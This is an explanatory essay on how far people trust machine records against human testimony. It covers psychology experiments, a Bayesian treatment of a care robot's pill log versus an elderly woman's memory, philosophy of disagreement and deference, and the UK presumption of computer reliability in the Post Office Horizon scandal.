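Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Beale and Lawrence, in *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom*, note that the preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did.

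The first exception suggests that Anna's daughter, who has to choose between two outside sources, will side with the log more readily than Anna, who has to give up her own answer. They could therefore disagree about the log even if they thought it equally reliable. But the tendency to keep one's own answer is limited, since people in the drone experiments abandoned theirs in most disagreements.

### Children choosing between a person and a robot

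Experiments with children come close to the daughter's position, because the child does not know the answer and has to choose between a human and a robot who disagree. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a person and a robot naming objects. The children first watched both name familiar objects, so they could tell who got the names right. Then the two gave different names to an object the children had never seen, and the children said which name they thought was correct.

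The children mostly believed whoever had been right before. When both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that the youngest leaned this way most strongly, and that older children increasingly preferred the human, especially one who had proved reliable. The children also tended to think that a person who gave wrong names was doing it on purpose, but they did not think this of a robot.

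Two other experiments had more mixed results. Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, describes one in which five-year-olds preferred to learn from a competent robot rather than an incompetent person, while three-year-olds had no preference. A truck-shaped robot did as well as a humanoid one. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports an experiment by researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design in which a human and a robot had both been inaccurate. Younger children were more likely to accept new information from the human.

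These results may be compatible, since young children could prefer a robot that makes no mistakes and still forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a robot's. But the experiments used different robots and procedures, so the difference in results could have another cause. The children in Stower and colleagues' study also watched videos online with a parent's help, and a talking robot may have appealed to them partly because it was new.

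In all these experiments, the children could see how accurate each speaker had been. The daughter usually can't, because she would need to have checked both her mother's memory and the log against the pill count on the same days.

### Why ratings and behaviour can point in opposite directions

People often say they find humans more credible than machines, even though they follow machines in many experiments. In *Humanoid Robots*, Finkel and Krämer (2022) showed each of 338 adults a one-minute video of a speech about a German education reform. The speaker was a person, a humanoid robot (Pepper or Nao) or an Amazon or Google smart speaker, and the speech was true or false. Participants then rated the speaker's competence, trustworthiness and goodwill on seven-point scales.

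Participants rated humans clearly higher than robots and smart speakers on trustworthiness and goodwill. On competence, they rated humans only 0.36 points above robots, and the ratings of humans and smart speakers did not differ significantly. Although the robots had human-like bodies, participants described even Pepper and Nao as rather machine-like.

Credibility has separate components, which explains part of the puzzle. Honesty and concern for the listener matter greatly to how much people like and trust a speaker, but somebody who wants to know how many dots there were, or whether a lid opened at 4 pm, mainly needs a competent source. The daughter may consider her mother far more honest and caring than the robot and still believe the log, because she doubts her mother's memory and not her sincerity. In the drone experiments, ratings of the robot's intelligence did predict who would follow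 it. A rating therefore predicts behaviour better if it measures competence at the task in question.

General trust ratings predict much less. In the medication study, those who followed the robot rated its performance at 4.68 on a scale from 0 to 7, and those who kept to the remembered time rated it at 4.25, which was not a significant difference. The thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords* found that a robot's looks made no difference to how far its statements misled people, and concluded that people may dislike or distrust some robots and still believe what they say. Similarly, in Stower and colleagues' study, a robot's mistakes made children less likely to believe it, but did not necessarily make them less keen to play with it.

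Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to belief, because a person may follow a robot to save time or avoid an argument. To find out whether people believe the robot, researchers would have to ask how likely they think its account is to be true, as well as what they would do. Holbrook and colleagues came closest to this by recording confidence before and after each disagreement. People who switched to the robot's answer remained only about 50% confident, so many of them acted on an account they still doubted.

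The form of the comparison may matter too. Each of Finkel and Krämer's participants rated only one speaker, while Riva and colleagues put a human's answer beside an AI's. Someone who rates a smart speaker alone can compare it only with her general impression of such devices, while someone who sees both answers has to think about which source is better at that particular task.

### What jurors might do

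Jurors know neither source, so they are in a purer version of the daughter's position. Beale and Lawrence use experiments from outside the courtroom to predict how jurors would respond to evidence from robots. They call it "a significant assumption" that the same effects would appear in court.

Some of those experiments test how a machine's design affects trust. In one, people rode in a simulated self-driving car that had an accident caused by another driver. Riders whose car had a name, a gender and a human voice trusted it more, and blamed it less, than riders in an otherwise identical car. In another, people thought that a robot with big eyes was more honest, and were more likely to take its health advice. If such effects carried over to a trial, a manufacturer could make a robot witness more believable without making it more accurate. Beale and Lawrence point out that lawyers already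 choose and coach human witnesses to seem believable. Jurors' judgments of a robot could at least be free of the racial bias that affects how they judge people.

A robot's looks may matter less than these examples suggest. The truck-shaped robot that taught children as well as a humanoid, the three kinds of drone adviser and the thesis on misleading robots point to little or no effect. The effect of physical presence is also disputed. In a review that Beale and Lawrence cite, 24 of 29 studies found an advantage for robots in the same room as the participants over those on a screen, but Holbrook and colleagues found no such advantage. In any case, a jury would more often see a printout than a robot.

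How people assign blame could affect whom they believe more than a robot's appearance does. Beale and Lawrence describe a study in which a human driver and an automated car both made errors before a pedestrian died, and people blamed the car less than the driver. A juror who assigns blame this way could also be quicker to suppose that the driver's account of the crash was false. This is an inference, since the study measured how people assigned responsibility, not whose report they believed.

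Jurors also tend to treat a witness's confidence as a sign that she is right, so they overestimate how accurate eyewitness identifications are. This puts an honest witness who admits uncertainty at a disadvantage against a robot's log. Anna might tell a court, "I think I left it on the table", while the log would read "taken".

### After people see a machine make a mistake

In a 2015 forecasting study by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, according to Beale and Lawrence's summary. Researchers call this "algorithm aversion". It is compatible with algorithm appreciation, because people may expect a great deal from an algorithm and then judge it against that expectation when they see it fail.

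Finkel and Krämer expected people to rate smart speakers and robots lower when they gave false information than when they gave true information, but the ratings were much the same. The method may explain why this result differs from Dietvorst's. Dietvorst's participants watched a forecaster being wrong, whereas Finkel and Krämer's only heard a speech, and nobody corrected it until the experiment was over. In an earlier test, readers had rated the false text 44 points less credible than the true one on a 101-point scale, so the listeners may have doubted the message without holding it against the machine.

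In the evacuation research, the timing of a robot's mistakes mattered. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. In the smoke-filled building, earlier mistakes made no difference, and participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. People under pressure may not consider a robot's record, or participants may have thought that a robot that got lost on the way to a meeting room could still know the exits.

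Trust also varies with age. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* describes a word-guessing game that 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played with a human or a robot partner. The partner gave a run of right answers and then a run of wrong ones. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children and the adults did, and became even more sceptical after the errors. This fits Stower and colleagues' finding that the preference for humans grew with age, but it seems to conflict with Vollmer's finding that seven- to nine-year-olds went along with robots that were plainly wrong. Vollmer's children had to contradict a whole group aloud, however, while those in the guessing game were judging a partner's answers.

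For a family, the effect of past accuracy therefore depends on which mistakes they notice. Suppose the log records a 4 pm pill as taken on a day when Anna was in hospital. Her daughter will remember that, and may dismiss the log for months, even if it was the only wrong entry in a thousand. But if the log records as taken a pill that Anna dropped under the armchair, the family may never find out, and the daughter will trust the log as much as before. Likewise, people in the drone experiments never learned which of the robot's verdicts were wrong.

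In Logg's research, professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

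## How to weigh two conflicting reports

Whether the people in these experiments should have followed the machine depends on how often each source makes each kind of mistake. If Anna's daughter knew or could guess those rates, she could combine the two accounts using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Her evidence on the evening of the dispute is a log entry that reads "taken" and her mother's denial.

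### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 90% gives odds of 9 to 1. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

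To see where the rule comes from, let *T* stand for "Anna took the pill", *R* for the log entry and *D* for her denial. The probability of *T* given both reports is

P(*T* | *R*, *D*) = P(*R*, *D* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*R*, *D*).

The probability that she did not take it has the same denominator, so dividing the first formula by the second cancels it:

P(*T* | *R*, *D*) / P(not *T* | *R*, *D*) = [P(*T*) / P(not *T*)] × [P(*R*, *D* | *T*) / P(*R*, *D* | not *T*)].

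Now suppose that the two reports are independent given the facts. This means that for somebody who already knew whether Anna took the pill, hearing one report would not help to predict the other. The last factor then splits in two, one for each source:

posterior odds = prior odds × [P(*R* | *T*) / P(*R* | not *T*)] × [P(*D* | *T*) / P(*D* | not *T*)].

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe this kind of independence as an idealised setting in which neither the human nor the machine has seen the other's answer.

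Some invented figures show how the rule works. Anna takes her 4 pm pill on 90% of days. The robot logs "taken" on 99% of the days when she takes it and on 5% of the days when she does not, usually because somebody opened the lid for another reason. Anna denies having taken the pill on 10% of the days when she did take it, because she has forgotten, and on 95% of the days when she did not. The log entry's likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, and the denial's is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The odds that she took the pill are therefore

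9 × 19.8 × 0.105 ≈ 18.8 to 1,

which is a probability of about 95%.

Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 days, Anna takes her pill on 9,000, and on 891 of those the robot logs the pill as taken but she denies taking it. She misses her pill on the other 1,000 days, and on about 48 of those the robot logs it as taken and she denies it. This conflict arises on about 939 days, and she took the pill on 891 of them.

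The daughter's figure of 95% already takes her mother's denial into account. Without a log, Anna's denial would have cut the probability from 90% to 49%, and the log entry raises it again. But the entry deserves that much weight only if the lid rarely opens for other reasons. Suppose a cleaner and two grandchildren often open the dispenser, so that the robot logs "taken" on 30% of the days when Anna misses her pill. The entry's likelihood ratio then drops to 3.3 and the probability that she took the pill to about 76%, although both accounts are the same as before.

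### From a probability to a decision

The daughter still has to advise her mother whether to take a pill now. Let *p* be the probability that Anna has already taken it. Taking another pill is the better choice if

(1 − *p*) × harm of a missed dose > *p* × harm of a double dose.

Anna should take the pill only if a missed dose is more harmful than a double dose by a factor greater than the odds that she already took it. With odds of 18.8 to 1, a missed dose would have to be about 19 times as harmful. If other people often open the dispenser, the odds fall to 3.1 to 1, and a little over three times is enough. For a drug where a missed dose is ten times as harmful as a double one, Anna should skip the pill in the first case and take it in the second, even though in both cases she has probably already taken it. A pharmacist can advise on the harms, but only the household knows how often other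 people open the dispenser.

The same figures can be used to calculate the value of a pill count. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the most it could reduce the expected harm of a decision, so even an accurate report has no value if it could not change what anyone does. Suppose a double dose does 1 unit of harm and a missed dose does 10. If the lid rarely opens by accident, the best choice without a count is to skip the pill, at an expected harm of about 0.5. If it often does, the best choice is to take the pill, at an expected harm of about 0.8. A reliable count would remove nearly all of that harm, so it is worth more in the second household.

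### Why general accuracy misleads in a dispute

A clerk who disputes a record in an accounting system may have a better than one in 10,000 chance of being right, even if the supplier truthfully says that only one record in 10,000 is wrong. The supplier's figure covers all records, and people do not dispute records at random.

Suppose a system holds a million records, of which 100 are wrong, and clerks notice and dispute 90 of the 100. Through confusion or dishonesty, they also dispute one in 5,000 of the correct records, or about 200. The manager therefore receives about 290 disputes, and the system is wrong in 90 of them, or about 31%. Among undisputed records, about one in 100,000 is wrong.

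Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The prior odds that a record is wrong are 1 to 9,999, and a dispute is 4,500 times as likely over a wrong record as over a right one (0.9 divided by 0.0002), so the posterior odds are about 0.45 to 1. The result depends heavily on how often people dispute correct records. If they disputed one correct record in 50,000, the system would be wrong in 82% of disputes, but if they disputed one in 500, it would be wrong in only about 4%. A manager deciding whom to believe should therefore ask how past disputes turned out, provided that somebody settled them without relying on the system.

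A clerk whom the system implicates in a theft is in a harder position, because guilty and innocent clerks alike deny stealing. The denial then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the manager has to compare how often clerks steal with how often the system shows a false shortfall. If clerks steal at three branches in every thousand and false shortfalls appear at two, then 40% of the clerks under suspicion are innocent. (How sure a court must be before it convicts anyone is a separate question.)

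Medical studies show the gap between an AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy in disputes. Campagner and colleagues collected data from seven studies in which clinicians made a yes-or-no judgement, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Because the questions were yes-or-no, exactly one of the two was right whenever they disagreed. The table, calculated from their counts, compares the AI's accuracy over all cases with its accuracy in cases where the clinician's first answer was the opposite of the AI's.

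| Study | Clinicians right, all cases | AI right, all cases | AI right, disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 56% |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 68% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 48% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 68% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 57% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 45% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 42% |

The AI was less accurate in disagreements than overall in every study, because disagreements leave out the easy cases that both sides get right. Five of the studies used simulated AI, so their designers largely decided how accurate it would be. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used real systems, each of which was right about three-quarters of the time overall but wrong in more than half of disagreements.

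### Reports that depend on each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the wrong answer when the same evidence is counted twice. Suppose the daughter sees "taken" on the robot's screen, in the family's phone app and in a weekly email, all of which come from one switch in the lid. Suppose also that the grandchildren often open the box, so the switch's ratio is 3.3. If she treats the three as independent reports, she multiplies by 3.3 three times and becomes 97% sure that her mother took the pill, when she should be 76% sure. The correct method is to ask how much more likely the second report is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the first report. A copy matches the original either way, so its ratio is 1.

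Overlap can be harder to spot than this. Amin and colleagues describe a doctor who counts a test result twice because they do not realise that an AI's recommendation already takes it into account. A care robot might similarly infer "probably taken" partly from Anna's habits. If the daughter then starts from her own knowledge that her mother takes the pill on 90% of days, she counts the habit twice.

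People often treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent, an error economists call correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of a person who makes this error while taking advice from a machine. If the person and the machine share little evidence, the advice helps. If they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and only a stronger machine improves them. If they share a great deal, either the person or the machine does better alone than the person does with advice. Extra information can never hurt, on average, somebody who combines evidence perfectly, so the damage in the model comes entirely from how the person uses the information.

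A single event can also mislead both sources. If the phone rings just after Anna opens the box, she may put the pill down, and by evening she may remember opening the box and conclude that she took it. The log also records the opening as a dose taken. Suppose that on days with a false "taken" entry, Anna denies taking the pill only half the time instead of 95% of the time. Her denial is then weaker evidence, so when it conflicts with the log, the probability that she took the pill rises from 95% to 97%. If she always either confirms or denies taking the pill, the share of agreements on "taken" that are wrong rises from about one in 3,200 to one in 320.

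*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses the danger of "false confirmation", in which a clinician whose mistake matches the AI's may feel surer of it and stop checking. In the colorectal study, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 13% of cases, about twice as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. This is probably because some lesions were hard for both. But in the X-ray study, joint errors were about as common as chance would predict.

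Influence between the sources can even make a denial stronger evidence, as when the robot tells Anna at five o'clock that she has taken her pill and she still denies it in the evening. Suppose that such a reminder cuts her false denials from 10% to 4% of the days when she took the pill, because it often brings back a real memory, and cuts her true denials from 95% to 60% of the days when she didn't. The denial's likelihood ratio falls from 0.105 to 0.067, making it stronger evidence against the log, and the probability that she took the pill drops to 92%.

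### When nobody knows the error rates

Few families would know the figures in these examples, but they can try a range of values. This table shows the probability that Anna took the pill for different error rates, with the other figures the same as in the first example.

| | Anna wrongly denies 2% of pills taken | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot logs "taken" on 1% of missed days | 95% | 99% | 99.6% |
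| 5% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 30% | 38% | 76% | 90% |

Only the ratio of the two error rates matters here, so knowing that one source errs twice as often as the other is useful even if nobody knows either rate. In most of the cases in the table, Anna probably took the pill. The exception is a household where she has an excellent memory and people often open the lid.

The robot's error rate on missed days is hard to measure. If Anna misses one pill in ten, a robot that logged "taken" every day would be right 90% of the time, and weekly pill counts would match its log in any week when she missed nothing. Testing the switch for an afternoon does not help either, because the rate depends on how often somebody opens the lid on a day when Anna misses her pill. For the drug whose missed dose is ten times as harmful as a double one, Anna should take the pill if the robot's error rate on missed days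 is above about 9%, and skip it if the rate is lower. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the daughter would need to check about 31 missed doses and find that the robot logged none of them as taken. That would take ten months if Anna misses one pill in ten.

Combining two sources without knowing how their errors are related is risky. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for sources that give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that claims they call 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a verdict, such as believing whoever is surer, will sometimes do worse than the least accurate source, unless the rule essentially always follows the same source. The theorem still allows one source to catch the other's obvious errors, as when a daughter who usually goes by the log rejects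 an entry from a day when Anna was in hospital.

### Equal weight or standing firm

Since the early 2000s, philosophers have debated the related question of how far a person should move towards the view of someone who disagrees. They mostly discuss epistemic peers, a term Kelly (2006) uses for people who are equals in qualities such as intelligence and thoroughness, and who have seen the same evidence and arguments.

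On the equal weight view, a person should think that a peer who disagrees is as likely to be right as she is. Elga (2007) defends this view in *Reflection and Disagreement* by imagining two friends who consider each other equally good judges of horse races but name different winners after watching a race. If each could reasonably be 70% confident in her own verdict, then after many such races each could become almost certain that she was the better judge, without ever learning a result, by assuming that the other had made most of the mistakes. Elga calls this absurd, because comparing verdicts gives neither friend any evidence about who is wrong.

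A family can make this mistake with a robot. Suppose Anna's daughter sides with the robot's log in twenty disputes without ever counting the pills, and concludes from those twenty "errors" that her mother's memory is failing. She has not checked whether the log is accurate. More frequent disputes would suggest that one of the two sources has become less accurate, but not which one.

Anna and the robot are not peers, because they have different evidence. On Elga's view, which extends to such cases, a person's probability that she is right should equal the probability she would have given beforehand, without working through the disputed question, to being right if they disagreed in these circumstances. If a friend thinks badly in hot weather, for example, her opinion counts for less on a hot day. Anna's daughter should likewise consider whether the robot lost power that afternoon or Anna had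 just woken from a nap. Her 95% is the kind of estimate Elga recommends.

Arguments against the equal weight view often start from an example by David Christensen, who defends a version of that view. Two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one says that each owes $28 while the other says $280. The first friend surely need not treat the two answers as equally likely. Elga replies that finding an answer absurd is one of the circumstances to consider when judging who is right, since people who find a peer's answer absurd usually turn out to be right. If the second friend finds $28 equally absurd, and each side has been right about equally often in such disputes, equal weight looks reasonable again.

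Anna can use the clarity of her memory in the same way. Suppose she has a vivid memory of leaving the pill on the table on half of the days when she does leave it there, but on only one in a thousand of the days when she takes it. If she has such a memory, the probability that she took the pill falls to 26%, despite the log. Her daughter can use this figure too if she believes Anna's description of the memory.

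Steadfast philosophers think that people may often keep their views in a disagreement. One version lets a person give her own judgement extra weight because it is hers, and Elga uses his horse race example to argue against it. Another, which Elga traces to Kelly, lets her keep her conclusion if she assessed the evidence correctly, even though her peer is just as confident. Their main objection to the equal weight view is that it seems to require spinelessness, since clever friends disagree about nearly every political and moral question. Elga answers that people rarely count such friends as peers. Two women who disagree about abortion probably also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so each already thinks the other unreliable on that whole group of questions. Whether somebody swallowed a pill isn't tied to other beliefs in that way.

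Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, defended a middle position called the Total Evidence View, which holds that what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that somebody disagrees. He objected that if both opinions always got equal weight, two people who had misjudged the evidence could make their conclusion reasonable just by agreeing on it. In Anna's dispute, the original evidence may still be under the armchair, and weighing the two accounts is no substitute for looking there.

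Under the equal weight view, the result can also depend on the order in which evidence arrives, which it should not. Suppose that Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that she took the pill, the robot's software gives 90%, and the daughter averages them to 50%. The daughter then finds new evidence that is four times as likely if Anna took it, and moves to 80%. If she had applied the evidence to each figure before averaging, she would have got 31% and 97%, which average 64%. Elga does not recommend plain averaging, but Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, finds a similar fault in Elga's framework. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order. The philosopher Weatherson adds that the equal weight view undermines itself, because capable philosophers reject it and its supporters would have to give those critics equal weight.

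### Deferring wholly to a better source

If one source is clearly better than the other, perhaps the daughter should simply adopt its answer. Linda Zagzebski claims that an authority's belief replaces a hearer's other reasons, relying largely on a track-record argument from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone who always follows a more accurate source will make exactly as many mistakes as that source. According to the argument, she can only make more if she mixes in her own less accurate judgement.

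Zagzebski thinks people should treat a source as an authority when they judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by working things out themselves. According to Baril's review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, even thermometers and GPS systems qualify. Anna's log could qualify too, since with the figures from the first example it is right on 98.6% of days and Anna is right on 90.5%.

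The same figures show that the log should not be believed in every dispute. If the log instead reads "not taken" and Anna insists that she took her pill, the prior odds are still 9 to 1. The entry's likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.95, and the ratio for Anna's claim is 0.90/0.05, or 18, assuming she always says either that she took the pill or that she didn't. The odds that she took it come to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. Here Anna is more likely to be right than the log, even though the log is more accurate overall. A daughter who believed the log in the first kind of dispute and Anna in the second would be right on 98.9% of days, slightly more often than the log.

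The track-record argument therefore holds only for people who cannot tell when the better source is wrong. More exactly, Campagner and colleagues proved that a decision-maker who overrules the more accurate source only when the two sources disagree will do better than both if and only if she is right more than half of the times she overrules it. In the MRI study, radiologists who stuck to their own answer against the AI's were right in 202 of 440 cases (46%), and their final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. In the X-ray study, orthopaedists who did the same were right in 45 of 54 cases, and their final decisions were 88% accurate, compared with 78% for the AI. The X-ray study was small, with 288 judgements by seven doctors.

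Jäger's 2022 article, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, collects further objections to deference. One is that a layperson may know something the authority does not. Bocheński, a trainee pilot, planned a flight at 9,500 feet, and his instructor told him, without giving reasons, that 5,500 feet was enough. Nothing showed that the instructor had considered Bocheński's calculations. Defenders of deference answer that an authority has usually weighed a layperson's reasons already, so adding them would count them twice. That answer does not work for a log, because a switch in a lid cannot have taken Anna's memory into account.

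Jäger also discusses an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann, who defend deference, say that once the layperson can check for herself, the question is no longer within the astronomer's field of authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose her authority whenever somebody looked up and saw the comet, which is odd. It seems simpler to say that the astronomer is still an authority and that the layperson now has very strong evidence of her own, as Anna did at 4 pm with the pill in her hand.

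### Deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the usual objections to total deference are stronger for AI systems than for human experts, because AI systems rarely show hesitation or give reasons that a user can check. Lange would have users follow an AI with a demonstrated record of superior accuracy, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

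- The question lies outside the area in which anybody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Anna's daughter would find these conditions useful as a checklist. A manufacturer may have validated its log for lid openings but not for swallowing, and the grandchildren's visits are a known source of recurring errors. But the last condition applies in nearly every dispute, because the robot never has access to what Anna remembers. The list therefore gives the daughter reason to stop deferring automatically, but she still needs the likelihood ratios to decide how far to believe the log. Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify for deference.

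Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that high predictive accuracy does not make a system a genuine expert. Majszak and Sartori defend the comparison between AI and human experts against another critic, Boisseau, in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026). They argue that the comparison was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and that one system could be both an instrument and an expert. The dispute does not affect Bayes' rule, which requires only a source's error rates.

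Pozzi and colleagues find three common proposals for disagreements between a clinician and an AI too crude: the clinician should defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask a second human. In their invented example, an AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. The doctor prefers monitoring alone, because the patient has had internal bleeding and is worried about having more. The two recommendations are based on different evidence and risks, so the doctor might reasonably settle on a short course of the drug. Such a compromise is a good way to resolve a disagreement about treatment, but none is possible over whether Anna swallowed her pill.

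Kempt and Nagel would require a second physician's opinion whenever an AI's diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Pozzi and colleagues object that there may not be time for this when a patient has a clot, and that the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. A second opinion also adds more if it is independent. A second doctor who examines the patient may notice something new, while one who only reads the same blurred scan may repeat the first doctor's mistake. Anna's daughter would learn much more from a neighbour who was in the kitchen at four o'clock than from one who has only seen the same log.

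## Courts that presume the computer is right

Criminal courts in England and Wales must assume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This presumption of reliability did great damage in the Post Office Horizon case, in which courts convicted hundreds of people using evidence from an accounting system that could show money as missing when it was not.

### From proof to presumption

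Until 2000 the law took nearly the opposite position. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A statement in a computer-produced document was admissible as evidence of a fact only if the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

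This meant paperwork for the police. In Computer Weekly's *Change to rules on computer evidence will be an 'outcome'*, John Bartlett, a former police officer who now heads investigations at the Post Office, recalled that "we had to do what were called system statements".

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, asked for views on dropping section 69. The Post Office's criminal law division supported the change, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", as Computer Weekly reported. It thought courts should hear computer evidence and any dispute should be about how much weight to give it. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament followed in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. Since 2000 courts have instead applied the presumption under common law, which is law developed by judges.

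The presumption settles much of the question of a printout's weight in advance, because a court that must assume the computer worked has no reason to discount the printout until the defendant provides one. This weakens the Post Office's argument, which sounds reasonable because a court can admit a printout and then give it little weight.

Critics say the Law Commission misunderstood how computers fail. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, Paul Marshall blames the false beliefs that operators can usually see a computer's errors and that most errors come from what operators type. If operators could usually see the errors, the presumption would be fairly harmless, because an innocent clerk could point to them. James Christie, who studied the commission's sources, concluded that it had misunderstood or misrepresented the main ones it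 cited in favour of repeal.

### What a defendant needs to rebut it

If a prosecutor produces a printout showing a branch £10,000 short and the clerk says she never took the money, the court assumes the computer was right. According to the Ministry of Justice, if the clerk can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecutor must prove that it was.

The clerk's denial is not enough to show that something "may" have gone wrong. Nor is the fact that her accounts fail to balance, since the prosecutor relies on the same fact. She needs evidence about the software, such as a list of known bugs, the system's error logs or reports of similar trouble at other branches. The company that owns the system, or its supplier, has all of these. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that the burden of challenging computer evidence often falls on the party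 who knows the technology least.

Each side in a case has to disclose relevant material to the other, so a defendant can ask for documents about the computer, and a judge can order the other side to provide them. In Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?*, the retired barrister Stephen Mason writes that lawyers for Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, asked for disclosure about the computer system, and three judges refused a total of four requests. The presumption may have made such refusals more likely. A judge who assumes that a computer works will see less point in searching for evidence that it doesn't, and the defendant cannot easily justify the search without already having some of that evidence.

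### How Horizon shortfalls became convictions

In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, and eventually used it in about 11,000 branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran these branches, entered their transactions and counted their cash, and Horizon showed whether the two matched. Prosecutions based on Horizon began in 2000, the year the presumption took effect.

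In these disputes, the screen showed a shortfall that the sub-postmaster could not explain, and the Post Office treated the figure as a real loss. It brought many of the prosecutions itself, without going through the state's prosecution service. In those cases it was the alleged victim, the prosecutor and the owner of the records that might have cleared the defendant.

According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the later public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of Horizon bugs that a sub-postmaster could not have seen, and did not tell the people it was prosecuting. Some of this may have been ignorance rather than concealment, since Prospect reports that the Post Office's lawyers and managers either refused to disclose the bug records or did not know that they existed elsewhere in the organisation. Even an honest prosecutor can deprive a defendant of the bug list by never asking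 the software engineers for it.

Misra was pregnant when she went to prison for theft. Lee Castleton, who contested his shortfall in a civil case, went bankrupt. Mason thinks the financial risk deterred others from suing.

The position changed when 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office in the High Court. Mr Justice Fraser ordered the Post Office to disclose documents, many of them incriminating. In December 2019 he concluded that software errors in Horizon could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The judgment did not decide what had happened to the money in each branch, but it meant that a shortfall recorded by Horizon could not prove theft on its own.

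Fraser had also read what Fujitsu's employees had told other courts about known bugs. Infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal* quotes his "very grave concerns" about the truth of that evidence, which led him to send the papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions. In some trials, then, a human witness vouched for the computer, so the presumption alone does not explain all the sub-postmasters' convictions, contrary to the usual account. A rule requiring proof might only have produced more such testimony.

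### Quashed convictions and redress

Courts began by reversing the convictions case by case. Southwark Crown Court overturned six in December 2020, and the Court of Appeal overturned 39 more four months later, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* recounts. Hundreds remained until Parliament quashed most of them at once with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. This was much quicker than hundreds of appeals, but no court examined the individual cases, so the Act may have cleared a few people who did steal.

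Published totals differ because they count different things. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, and says the Post Office prosecuted many more people. Computer Weekly reported that 736 people had been prosecuted on Horizon evidence, at a time when courts had overturned 65 convictions. These two accounts cannot both be right, and the 736 may be a count of convictions. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. The Department for Work and Pensions separately prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. In July 2026, critics were complaining that the department was slow to review those cases (Computer Weekly, *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, 2026).

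Over 14,000 people have received compensation. Most of them were never convicted of anything, and many had paid the Post Office for losses that Horizon reported.

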